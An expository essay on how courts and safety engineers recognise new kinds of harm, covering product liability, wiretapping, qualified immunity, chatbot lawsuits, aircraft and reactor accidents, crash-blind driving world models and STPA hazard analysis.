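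Levi illustrated his account of changing legal categories with the American law on dangerous products. In the nineteenth century, someone who carelessly made or repaired a product generally owed damages only to the other party to the contract. The leading case was *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), in which an English mail-coach driver sued after his coach broke down and injured him. The man responsible for repairs had a contract with the postmaster general but none with the driver, so the driver lost. Lord Abinger, one of the judges, warned that if the driver won, every passenger and even passers-by could sue.

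New York's highest court made an exception in *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852). A medicine dealer had labeled belladonna, a deadly poison, as extract of dandelion. A druggist bought it and used it in good faith to fill a prescription. The court held the dealer liable to the poisoned patient, who had no contract with him, because his mistake had put human life in "imminent danger". The judges added that someone who built a wagon badly would owe nothing to a person who later hired it.

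Over the next six decades, the same court had to decide which other products were enough like poison.

| Year | What failed | Was the maker or seller liable to someone other than the buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Mislabeled poison | Yes |
| 1870 | Balance wheel of a circular saw | No |
| 1873 | Steam boiler | No |
| 1882 | Painters' scaffold, 90 feet high | Yes |
| 1908 | Bottle of aerated water | Yes |
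| 1909 | Coffee urn | Yes |
| 1916 | Car wheel | Yes |

In the saw case, the judges reasoned that a wheel was not dangerous in the way poison or gunpowder was. A well-built scaffold isn't dangerous in that way either, but judges still held the builder liable when a painter fell from a badly built one. By the time of the coffee urn case, "inherently dangerous" covered things that hurt people only if someone had made them carelessly, which is true of most machines, including the saw.

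*MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916) arose after Donald MacPherson's car collapsed because one wheel had spokes of defective wood. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and sold the car to a dealer, who sold it to MacPherson. The trial judge told the jury that a car isn't inherently dangerous but could become "imminently dangerous" if badly built. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the case did not depend on such "verbal niceties". Under his test, a manufacturer has to take care if its product will probably injure people when carelessly made, and if it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again. Buick's car met this test because it was designed to go fifty miles an hour, it had three seats, and the dealer who bought it was almost certain not to ride in it.

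Cardozo drew mainly on his own court's decisions, but he also cited a Kentucky decision about cars, English cases about a ship's staging and a defective truck, and a law-review article. He also used the property-law rule that a landlord who lets a building for public entertainment can be liable to its visitors.

Chief Judge Willard Bartlett, dissenting, thought precedent required the opposite result. He argued that at eight miles an hour, the speed MacPherson had been driving, a bad wheel was no more dangerous on a car than on a carriage, and courts had consistently rejected such claims over carriages. Cardozo drew a widely applicable principle from the same cases that Bartlett read as a general rule with a few exceptions.

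Bartlett also pointed out that the wheel's maker had supplied Buick with 80,000 wheels, none of which had proved to contain defective wood before this accident. By the rule of three, even that record is compatible with a defect in about one wheel in 27,000, assuming that defects come to light. Cardozo considered what would happen if a wheel failed, rather than how often wheels had failed, and concluded that injury was almost certain.

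His reasoning reached Britain's highest court in 1932, in a case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. Lord Macmillan traced the American law from the mislabeled poison case to the car wheel case and thought it had advanced considerably.

The car was a new category, and the judges dealt with it by applying a factor they had already recorded in cases about scaffolds and urns. In that sense precedent worked well. But the harm was never hard to see. Lord Abinger knew in 1842 that a broken coach could injure its driver, and he denied the claim because he feared endless lawsuits. By 1916 the judges' view of who should pay had changed, so these cases are weak evidence about harms that nobody has yet identified.

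### Privacy and the telephone

Privacy is a better test, because people had to describe the harm before courts could do much about it. In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, published "The Right to Privacy" in the *Harvard Law Review*. New cameras could photograph people without their cooperation, and newspapers were printing gossip about private life. A person exposed in this way might have lost no property and couldn't sue for libel if the story was true.

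Warren and Brandeis drew their argument from old cases. English courts had stopped people from publishing private letters and a publisher from describing etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure. The judges based these rulings on property or breach of confidence. Warren and Brandeis replied that the law protected even worthless letters, so the judges must really have been protecting a right "to be let alone". In effect, they added a factor to the list and argued that past verdicts had always depended on it.

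State courts disagreed about whether to recognize a right to privacy when the first claims reached them. In 1902 New York's highest court heard a claim from Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had used on about 25,000 advertisements without her consent. The judges rejected the claim by four to three, partly because no precedent recognized a right to privacy. New York's legislature created one by statute the next year. In 1905 Georgia's supreme court accepted a similar claim from a man whose photograph had appeared in an insurance advertisement.

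Courts took much longer to recognize the harm of wiretapping. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and most of the precedents concerned officers who had entered a building or taken papers. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), federal agents had listened to a Seattle bootlegger's telephone calls for months by tapping wires outside his home and office. The Supreme Court held, by five to four, that this was not a search, because the agents had not entered his property or taken any physical object. Brandeis, by then a justice, dissented. He argued that the amendment's framers knew only crude ways of invading privacy, and that courts should apply it to subtler ones as people invented them.

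The majority's approach lasted for decades, with odd results.

| Case | How officers listened | Did the Court call it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmstead* (1928) | Tapped wires outside the suspect's premises | No |
| *Goldman* (1942) | Held a listening device against an office wall | No |
| *Silverman* (1961) | Pushed a spike microphone into a wall until it touched a heating duct | Yes |
| *Katz* (1967) | Fixed a microphone to the outside of a telephone booth | Yes |

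The people in *Goldman* lost as much privacy as those in *Silverman*, but the Court ruled differently because in *Silverman* a spike had gone a short way into a wall. Trespass had usually accompanied invasions of privacy, and judges treated it as the test, much as a classifier can learn to rely on a feature that merely tends to occur in harmful messages. In *Katz* the Court dropped the trespass requirement and asked whether the speaker had justifiably relied on being private.

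Congress restricted wiretapping by statute in 1934, so people had some protection during those 39 years. The harm was also less novel than it appeared from the search cases. Justice Hugo Black, the only dissenter in *Katz*, noted that English common law had long condemned eavesdropping as a nuisance, although he concluded that the framers had therefore known about it and chosen not to ban it. A wiretap was a new form of the harm in those old nuisance cases, but it depended on a factor that was new to the search cases, where nobody had recorded what officers could overhear without going in.

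### When only a matching precedent will do

The judges in these cases were free to accept a claim that no earlier decision covered. A US doctrine called qualified immunity takes away much of that freedom, so it is a natural test of strict precedent. People can sue government officials who violate their constitutional rights, but since 1982 officials have owed damages only if earlier law had "clearly established" that their conduct was unlawful. The Supreme Court reasons that officials deserve fair warning. In terms of the formal models, the official wins every case that precedent leaves open.

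Courts have sometimes required an earlier case with very similar facts. *Qualified Immunity and Obvious Constitutional Violations* quotes a federal judge's summary of the rule: "No precedent = no clearly established law = no liability." The Cato Institute's *Examining Civil Rights Litigation Reform, Part 1* describes *Baxter v. Bracey*, in which police released a dog on a man who had surrendered by sitting with his hands up. The judges found this too different from an earlier case that had condemned the use of a dog on a suspect who surrendered by lying down. According to the Cato Institute, another officer, who shot at a harmless dog and hit a child, received immunity because no earlier case had involved those facts. In *Jessop*, the plaintiffs accused police officers of stealing their money and lost because they could cite no decision that specifically forbade it.

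The way a court describes the facts can decide a case, as it decided the scope of the ginger-beer ruling. Anthony Novak spent four days in jail after he made a Facebook page mocking the police in Parma, Ohio. A jury acquitted him, and he sued. The appeals court accepted that his jokes were protected speech, as Tiezzi, McNamara and Pohl (2024) recount in *Unaccountable*. But Novak had also deleted comments that called the page a fake and copied an official warning about it. No earlier case clearly established a right to do those things, so the officers won. The Institute for Justice, which published the study, represented Novak. Both it and the Cato Institute campaign against qualified immunity, so they choose examples that make it look bad.

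The Supreme Court has allowed an exception for obvious wrongs. In *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002), Alabama prison guards had handcuffed Larry Hope to a post in the sun for seven hours, shirtless and with almost nothing to drink. The justices held that officials can have fair warning that their conduct is unlawful "even in novel factual circumstances". They called the cruelty obvious, though they also relied on an earlier decision against chaining prisoners to fences and cell bars. In *Taylor v. Riojas* (2020), Texas guards had kept Trent Taylor for six days in two filthy cells, the first covered in feces and the second flooded with sewage. A lower court agreed that this was unconstitutional but granted the guards immunity because no precedent clearly covered such a short stay. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without citing a closely matching case.

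This exception helps most with wrongs that anyone would recognize at once. For example, people can see that leaving a man in sewage is wrong without a precedent, because the cruelty is familiar even if the exact facts are new. A harm that depends on a new factor is rarely this obvious, at least until someone explains it.

### How often the missing precedent matters

Plaintiffs seldom overcome qualified immunity at the Supreme Court. Schwartz (2018) reports in *The Case Against Qualified Immunity* that the justices found a violation of clearly established law in two of about 32 cases from 1982 to 2018. Tiezzi and colleagues count two of 24 cases between 2002 and 2020 in which the justices relied on the obviousness of the violation.

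Tiezzi and colleagues used software to classify 5,526 federal appeals from 2010 through 2020. Judges granted immunity in 54%, denied it in 26%, and gave mixed rulings or didn't decide the point in the rest. The 54% doesn't measure how often the lack of a precedent defeated a good claim, because a court can also grant immunity after finding that the official did nothing unlawful. The study's legal experts often couldn't tell which reason a court had relied on.

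They also found that appeals courts publish opinions at very different rates, which matters because most of these courts create binding law only when they publish. The Seventh and Eighth Circuits, which publish more than three-quarters of their immunity opinions, had 216 and 236 statements of clearly established law. The Third Circuit serves a population of similar size but publishes only about a quarter, and it had 101. The same mistreatment can therefore be actionable in one region and not in another simply because one has more binding cases.

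Variety among the cases may matter too. When officials appealed after losing in a lower court, they won outright in 34% of appeals with free-speech or other First Amendment claims and 23% of those with excessive-force claims. Tiezzi and colleagues suggest that speech cases differ more from one another, which makes a matching precedent harder to find. The gap is consistent with strict precedent, but the two groups of cases also differ in many other ways.

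Immunity ends fewer lawsuits than these figures might suggest. In *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017), Schwartz studied suits against police and other law-enforcement officers in federal trial courts. She found 979 suits in which officers could have raised immunity, and it led to dismissal in 38 of them (3.9%). Her count can't include people who never sued because a lawyer told them that no earlier case matched theirs.

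The rule can also keep new precedents from forming. Since 2009, judges have been able to grant immunity without deciding whether the official broke the law. When they leave that question undecided, the next victim of the same conduct still has no precedent to cite. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, cites a Reuters analysis that found plaintiffs won 57% of immunity cases in 2005–07 and 45% in 2017–19. The timing is consistent with the 2009 change having caused the drop, but doesn't prove it.

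It is doubtful that the rule serves its purpose of warning officials in practice, since precedents can warn only officials who learn about them. Schwartz compared 284 court decisions on police force with what officers were taught and, according to the Cato Institute, concluded that officers don't study this law at all.

Courts still disagree about the exception for obvious wrongs. Barnes (2024), in *The Obvious Violation Exception to Qualified Immunity*, examined the published lower-court opinions that cited *Taylor* in its first three years and found the exception "viable, albeit underused". Some courts had applied it well beyond prison conditions. But a judge on the Fifth Circuit (2025), which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, complained that most of his colleagues had refused to apply it to free speech. The question reached the Supreme Court in 2026 in a dispute over religious leaflets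 on a public sidewalk in Louisiana. In briefs urging the justices to hear the case, the Beacon Center (2026) asked them to confirm that the exception isn't limited to cruel punishment, and the Manhattan Institute warned of a "first-victim" rule, under which the first person to suffer a new abuse gets no remedy.

### The cases people remember

Law students read *MacPherson* and *Katz* because those decisions changed the law. They are less likely to read about claims that failed and were never revived, so famous cases make courts look better at recognizing new harms than they are.

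The famous cases also make recognition look quick, since each opinion describes one dispute. In New York, 46 years passed between the saw wheel case and the car wheel case. *Katz* came 39 years after *Olmstead*, and police had been tapping telephones since the 1890s. Even these figures start from a complaint or practice that happened to be recorded. To say how long recognition usually takes, historians would have to search for people who were injured and never sued.

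An assessment of how courts handled new kinds of harm should also count the false alarms. In the 1970s and 1980s, many American families sued over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that they believed had caused birth defects. Some juries awarded damages, and the manufacturer stopped selling the drug in 1983. Large studies found no such effect, and in 2013 US regulators approved a drug with the same active ingredients. A legal system that accepted every alleged new harm would never miss a real one, but it would make many more mistakes like this.

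### Lawsuits over chatbots

The current lawsuits over AI chatbots avoid some of this hindsight, because nobody knows yet which of them will be famous. In June 2026, a parent suing OpenAI was reported to blame ChatGPT for not doing enough to prevent a child's suicide (Washenko, 2026, *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*). Another mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death (CBS News, 2026, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In October, the legal organization Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two over harm to mental health. These are all allegations, not court findings.

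The plaintiffs have to fit such events into categories that courts already use. If a chatbot is a product, its maker can be liable for a defective design, under law that goes back to the car wheel case. If its answers are speech, the First Amendment may protect them. The category mattered in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what to eat. The federal appeals court for California held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher wasn't liable. Earlier rulings had treated aviation charts as products, but the court said a chart is different because it is a technical tool, more like a compass. A chatbot has something in common with both the encyclopedia and the chart.

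The first major ruling came in a case against Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued it after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the characters, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of her claims proceed, including one for negligence. Conway treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, such as the lack of a check on users' ages, but not where it concerned the ideas expressed in conversations. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence.

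Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could be wrong, and the journalist hadn't believed the story. False accusations are an old harm, so the judge could apply the usual tests for defamation without deciding what kind of thing a chatbot is.

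In medical cases, a judge might compare a chatbot to a book or to a doctor. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor claims that bad advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. They argue that it was in effect practicing medicine without a license. The parents' case looks weak if a judge compares the chatbot to a book about mushrooms, but a book can't draw up a schedule for one particular patient. Comparing the chatbot to a doctor accounts for that difference and brings in duties that publishers don't have.

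The harm can also reach people who never used the chatbot. One woman's suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. The best-known precedent for such a duty is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A telephone company has no such duty, even if a caller plans a murder on its lines. OpenAI is somewhere between the two, because its software responds to what users tell it but usually no person reads the conversation.

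Most of these claims involve harms that courts recognized long before chatbots, such as encouraging a suicide or giving dangerous medical advice. The dispute is largely about who is liable, as it was with the car wheel. A claim against the undemanding chatbot that the app reviewer had to judge would be much harder to bring. Its users lose patience with their friends over a year or so, and no single conversation causes the harm. A plaintiff has to show an injury and its cause, so judges probably wouldn't consider this harm until researchers had described it and somebody had suffered badly enough to sue.

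## What accident records showed about new technologies

A lawsuit over a dangerous machine starts after the injury, but a regulator has to decide whether a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers. The precedents engineers have for that decision are service records and accident reports.

### Failure rates for machines nobody has used

The failure rate of a machine in wide use is easy to calculate. If an army's trucks break down 50 times in 100,000 hours of driving, the rate is one breakdown per 2,000 hours, and next year's rate should be similar if the conditions are. But even such data can mislead when conditions change. The US infantry's data on its rifles became a poor guide in Vietnam, where the air was unusually humid and soldiers' discipline had changed.

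A machine that has never been in service has no accident record, as the sociologist John Downer explains in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects each safety-critical system on a new airliner to run for more than a billion hours, on average, before it fails. Showing this by testing one unit would take over 114,000 years, a figure Downer takes from the computer scientist John Rushby. Testing a thousand units at once would still take 114 years. Even a billion hours without a failure wouldn't be enough, because by the rule of three that result is compatible with a rate of three failures per billion hours.

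Engineers use backups when they need a failure rate too low to establish by testing. Tests can show that a part has a one in 10,000 chance of failing during some period. If an identical part can take over from it, the chance of losing both is one in 100 million, but only if nothing makes them fail together. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in June 1982, when volcanic ash clogged them. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, and the industry thought losing all four was so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft had sunk below the ash cloud, and it landed in Jakarta.

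Volcanic ash was new to the people who had done the calculation, and they would not have learned of it from any number of ordinary engine failures. Tests have the same weakness, because a test has to resemble real service in every way that matters, and nobody has a complete list of those ways. The FAA, for example, requires engine makers to fire freshly killed birds from a cannon into a running engine, and engineers still argue about which birds to use, how many, and how fast.

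### Why forecasts for new airliners come true

The FAA's forecasts have usually been right, although this reasoning implies that they should be unreliable. The forecasts can be checked because airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for decades. Downer calls this unexpected accuracy the aviation paradox.

Downer's explanation is that the FAA doesn't really rely on the tests. A new airliner is a slightly altered old one, so regulators can look up how its predecessors performed and judge that the changes won't make things worse. Manufacturers waited until air forces had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners, although both promised to save a lot of fuel. He calls this reluctance to change "design stability."

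Investigators find out exactly why an aircraft crashed, and designers correct the detail responsible. The historian Edward Constant called this recursive practice. Each correction still applies to the next model because the design is much the same. Over seventy years, manufacturers have in effect refined a single design.

Downer tests the argument within aviation by looking at Concorde, the supersonic airliner. It flew more than twice as fast as other airliners and needed new wings, alloys and landing gear, so older aircraft were a poor guide to it. Only 14 Concordes ever carried passengers, and they made about 50,000 flights in all, with one crash, near Paris in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was roughly ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners, although people remember it as safe because it crashed only once in 27 years.

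If ordinary airliners crash once in a million flights, an equally safe Concorde would have had about a 5% chance of crashing in 50,000 flights. Concorde crashed once, so it was probably less safe, but one crash is too little evidence to tell by how much.

Nuclear reactors have even less history to draw on. The world had about 400 in 2011. Even if they had all run continuously since 1954, they would have accumulated about 200 million hours, well short of a billion. They also differ greatly in how they work, and builders adapt each one to local risks such as floods and earthquakes. After the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts often argued that those designs had little bearing on other plants. Downer replies that if accidents at other plants are irrelevant, so are their years without accidents. Regulators therefore must judge reactors from tests and models, which he thinks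 can't support the confidence placed in them.

Later events complicate the part about airliners. The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of one of the most widely flown aircraft in the world, but one crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had added software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and in both crashes the sensor's reading was wrong. The MAX looked familiar, as the magnet set did to the toy inspector, but design stability protects passengers only if engineers can tell which changes are small.

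### Does it matter if most technology works?

Some historians of engineering think this kind of argument is overdone. Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Walter Vincenti, an engineer who wrote about the history of his field, argued that engineers want useful knowledge and can manage without certainty. For example, bridges stay up even though no test of steel reproduces every condition a bridge will be exposed to.

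Downer accepts this for most engineering but not for claims of extreme reliability, where even a slight doubt about the tests matters. Suppose engineers calculate that a part will fail once in a billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked something that makes it fail once in a million. The expected rate is then about 11 failures per billion hours instead of one. The same oversight would not noticeably change the expected failure rate of a kettle that breaks once in 10,000 hours.

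This seems right, and it limits the scope of Downer's argument. Someone judging a new kettle can rely on tests and on experience with old ones without much worry. The problem arises with machines that could kill hundreds of people in a single failure.

### The Comet

In May 1952 the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so the difference in pressure between the cabin and the outside air was about 50% greater than usual. Every flight pressurized and depressurized the cabin. Repeated loading can cause fatigue, in which metal cracks under a load it has already borne thousands of times.

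The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) explains why the manufacturer thought the Comet's cabin was safe. Its engineers believed that a cabin that had survived twice its working pressure would never fail from fatigue in normal use, and the British regulator agreed. As doubts about this grew in 1953, the company repeatedly pressurized a section of cabin. The section lasted 18,000 cycles, more than the roughly 10,000 flights the company expected an aircraft to make in its lifetime.

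On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up near the island of Elba after 1,290 pressurized flights, killing all 35 people on board. The airline suspended its Comet services while a committee considered possible causes, including gusts, wing fatigue, and fire. The committee thought fire the most likely. The company's designers didn't suspect the cabin, because a test section had lasted 18,000 pressurization cycles. Britain's Air Safety Board acknowledged that nobody had found the cause but recommended that the modified aircraft return to service, and flights resumed on March 23. On April 8 another Comet broke up near Naples, after only 900 pressurized flights.

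Government investigators then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized its cabin. This aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurized flights, and it failed after the equivalent of 1,830 more. The crack had started at the corner of a window, where measurements suggested that the stress reached about 43,000 pounds per square inch, two-thirds of what the metal could stand. The company had used a figure of 28,000, an average over two or three inches of skin. In the wreckage from Elba, investigators traced the first break to a radio aerial window in the roof, where a fatigue crack had probably begun at the edge of a bolt hole.

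The company's test section had lasted about six times as long as the aircraft in the tank. The inquiry noted that a stiff bulkhead at the end of the section, close to the windows, might have changed the stress around them. Engineers have since pointed to another reason it lasted longer. Before the fatigue test, the company had loaded the same section about 30 times to between its working pressure and double that, to prove the cabin's strength. This slightly stretched the metal at the window corners and left it compressed when the pressure dropped. Compression slows the growth of cracks, so the section was a poor guide to how long the aircraft would last in service.

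Even a representative section would have been only one example. The inquiry heard that the fatigue lives of nominally identical structures can vary by a factor of at least nine under high stress. If the test section was one of the strongest, the weakest cabins might have lasted only 2,000 flights.

Engineers already knew about metal fatigue in 1954 and tested wings for it. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that the government's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing *No Highway*, a Nevil Shute novel in which a scientist predicts that fatigue will bring down an airliner. In the novel, the tail breaks, not the cabin. The Comet's cabin was a new category, and engineers could have applied what they knew about wings to it. They had begun to, but went no further because a test cabin had lasted 18,000 pressure cycles. After the accidents, manufacturers rounded off their windows.

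### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On April 28, 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when 18 feet of its roof tore away. Rushing air swept a flight attendant out of the cabin to her death. The pilots landed the plane with the other 94 people on board.

Boeing had planned for cracks in the fuselage skin. Metal straps divided the skin into panels about ten inches square, and a crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn and open a flap, letting the air out gently. As Downer recounts in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), Boeing assumed that the worst damage would come from a broken engine blade and designed the skin to survive a 40-inch crack. When it drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurized section, the skin flapped open as planned. Boeing also pressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it planned for, without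 causing any major cracks.

The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* describes the process that these tests missed. Neighboring sheets of skin overlapped by about three inches, and Boeing joined them with glue and three rows of rivets. On early 737s the glue was meant to carry the load, but some joints bonded badly because the glue collected moisture if it was too cold and set too soon if it was too warm. Water seeped in, corrosion forced the sheets further apart, and the load shifted to the rivets. Their sunken heads had left a sharp edge in the upper sheet, and tiny cracks grew from one rivet hole after another. Each crack was too short to matter on its own, but they lay in a line and suddenly joined into one that the straps couldn't stop.

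Boeing's test fuselage was new, properly glued and dry. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had made 89,680 flights, averaging 24 minutes, in salty air. As with the two blood-clot drugs, the parts had looked acceptable separately but were dangerous in combination.

Regulators later required manufacturers to use full-scale fatigue tests to show that such widespread cracking won't occur within an aircraft's planned life. They also ordered airlines to control corrosion and replace parts of the old joints.

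Downer calls Aloha an epistemic accident, one that happens because engineers held a false belief for good reasons. He thinks engineers could not have found the mistake with the knowledge available, because tests and experience supported the false belief as well as they supported many true ones. He contrasts epistemic accidents with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which several trivial faults happen to coincide in a complicated system. A normal accident is unlikely to happen the same way twice, so engineers learn little from it. An epistemic accident will probably recur until somebody corrects the belief, so it is a very useful precedent for later designs. Downer expects more epistemic accidents in novel machines, because engineers have had less time to find their false beliefs about them.

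### The Rasmussen study and Three Mile Island

Downer follows Perrow in treating the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, as a normal accident. Four years earlier, a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen had published a study of reactor safety for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Too few meltdowns had occurred to calculate a rate from them, so the team combined failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts into chains of events that could lead to one. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. According to Downer, regulators took the study as a reason to stop examining the effects of a major disaster.

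At Three Mile Island, a problem with a water filter cut off the main water supply that carried heat away from the reactor. The valves for the backup supply were closed, and a tag hid one of the lights that would have shown this. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, then stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. Reactor coolant escaped for more than two hours. The instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped from the plant.

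The study had predicted much of this. It found that small leaks of coolant, including leaks through stuck valves, contributed more to the risk than the rupture of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on, and that human error played an important role. The presidential commission that investigated the accident pointed out that, on the study's figures, an accident of this type was to be expected in the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had already run. The study's estimate for a melted core was one in 20,000 reactor-years, which made the chance of one in that time only about 2%.

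The study didn't include the possibility that a crew would misunderstand a leak and turn down cooling equipment that was working. Its analysis of human error dealt mainly with omissions, such as failing to reopen a valve after maintenance. It also examined two plants of other designs, so it was a weaker guide to this one. Still, it came much closer to predicting the accident than a count of past meltdowns could have.

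### Warnings that people had

In the 1970s the sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters and found that each had followed warnings that nobody acted on. If he is right about most accidents, the main problem is that people neglect the records they have, and gaps in those records matter less.

Three Mile Island fits his account better than Perrow's, because the most important part of this supposedly unrepeatable accident had already happened at another plant. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling for the same reason the Three Mile Island crew later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and wasn't damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo urging clearer instructions for operators, but those instructions hadn't reached the crew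 at Three Mile Island when its own valve stuck.

There had also been warnings before the Concorde crash in Paris, which began when a tire ran over a strip of metal and burst, throwing debris at a fuel tank. French investigators counted 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tires on Concordes, six of which had led to a punctured tank.

The Aloha accident is harder to classify. Airlines had reported corrosion in the 737's joints since 1970, and Boeing changed the design in 1972. By 1987 inspectors had found fatigue cracks in several joints, and Boeing recommended checking all the joints of that kind. The FAA required checks of only one pair, because its statistics showed that those were the most likely to crack and because checking the rest would be a lot of work. The joint that failed wasn't in that pair, although inspectors had already found cracks in the matching joint on the other side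 of the fuselage. Boeing had also told Aloha that its most heavily used 737s were deteriorating.

The record therefore did not show that small cracks could join so fast and spread past the straps. But it did show that the joints were corroding and cracking, and airlines could have repaired them without knowing anything about the straps. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident mainly to Aloha's failure to find the damage. Downer is persuasive about the engineers' false belief, but it doesn't follow that the accident was unavoidable.

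He replies that warnings stand out only in hindsight, because every working system is full of small irregularities. That is a fair point about the crack the passenger noticed. It is less convincing about the memo after Davis-Besse or Boeing's advice to check every joint, because the people who wrote those recognized the danger beforehand. Nobody has counted how many similar memos warned of accidents that never happened, so it is hard to say how much safer anyone would be for acting on all of them.

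### Records with hardly any crashes

Investigators could learn from the Comet and Aloha accidents because they were in the record, but an AI system may have to learn from a record that leaves accidents out. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, November 2026) examines AI models that take a camera image and a planned route and generate a video of what will happen next. A self-driving car could use such a world model to compare possible actions before choosing one.

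Most driving footage ends safely, since crashes are rare and the people who record it try to avoid them. The dangerous situations in a model's training footage are therefore mostly ones that somebody got out of. The researchers took 100 dashcam scenes that had ended in a crash and gave each model the image from half a second before impact, along with the route the car had taken. They also tested the models on 50 uneventful scenes from the same collection.

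| Model | Training videos | Collisions predicted in 100 real crashes | Collisions predicted in safe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | Mostly safe driving | 9 | 2% |
| GEM | Mostly safe driving | 12 | 2% |
| The researchers' own model | Safe driving and crashes | 86 | 8% |

Vista's videos showed the vehicles avoiding 91 of the real collisions, and GEM's showed them avoiding 88. Often the car carrying the camera slowed down or stopped, contrary to its planned route, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In some videos the other vehicle faded away.

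This could affect whether a car brakes. In six trials, the researchers moved a dummy pedestrian across the path of a van driven by a person and had the models choose at several moments whether to continue or brake. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model always chose to brake, while Vista did so 30% of the time. Before the dummy moved, the new model chose to brake needlessly in 10% of cases, and Vista never did.

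The improvement may not come entirely from the crash videos, because the researchers also trained their model to focus more on other road users. The test crashes came from the same collection as the training crashes, so the experiment shows that a model can learn about a harm from added examples, but not how it would handle a kind of crash missing from the videos. A person who has never seen a collision can usually tell when two cars are about to hit each other, because the gap is closing and neither has room to stop. Vista and GEM were trained on many videos of moving cars, but the gap in those videos nearly always stopped closing in time.

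## Hazard analysis without an accident history

Engineers can predict some accidents without having seen similar ones. In hazard analysis, they start from the losses they want to prevent and work out how the machine, its software and its operators could cause those losses.

Many of the older methods are designed mainly to find parts that could fail. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is broader, and chemical companies have relied on it for about 60 years. A team goes through a plant's design and considers what would happen if conditions departed from it, for example if a pipe had no flow or a tank had too much pressure.

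### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that looking for failures misses a growing share of accidents. Software, which doesn't wear out like a valve, usually causes a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous. The mistake is typically in the requirements, which describe what the software should do. A record of component failures won't reveal such mistakes, because no component failed.

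In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give a harmless example from Washington State's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on a moving ferry met this condition, so the device disabled the rental cars, which blocked the ferries until tow trucks came. Nobody could have found the problem by testing the device or the ferry separately.

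The same kind of mistake contributed to a fatal accident at Warsaw in September 1993. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in a crosswind on a wet runway, and the pilots tried to use the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow an aircraft on the ground. The A320's software was designed to block the reversers until the aircraft had landed, because a reverser that deploys in flight can be catastrophic. When one deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in 1991, all 223 people on board died.

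According to Thomas's *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, the software required two signs of a landing: at least 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear strut, and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. But the aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid over the water. The reversers didn't deploy until nine seconds after touchdown, when the aircraft was 1,525 meters along a 2,800-meter runway. It ran off the end and caught fire. Two people died and 51 suffered serious injuries.

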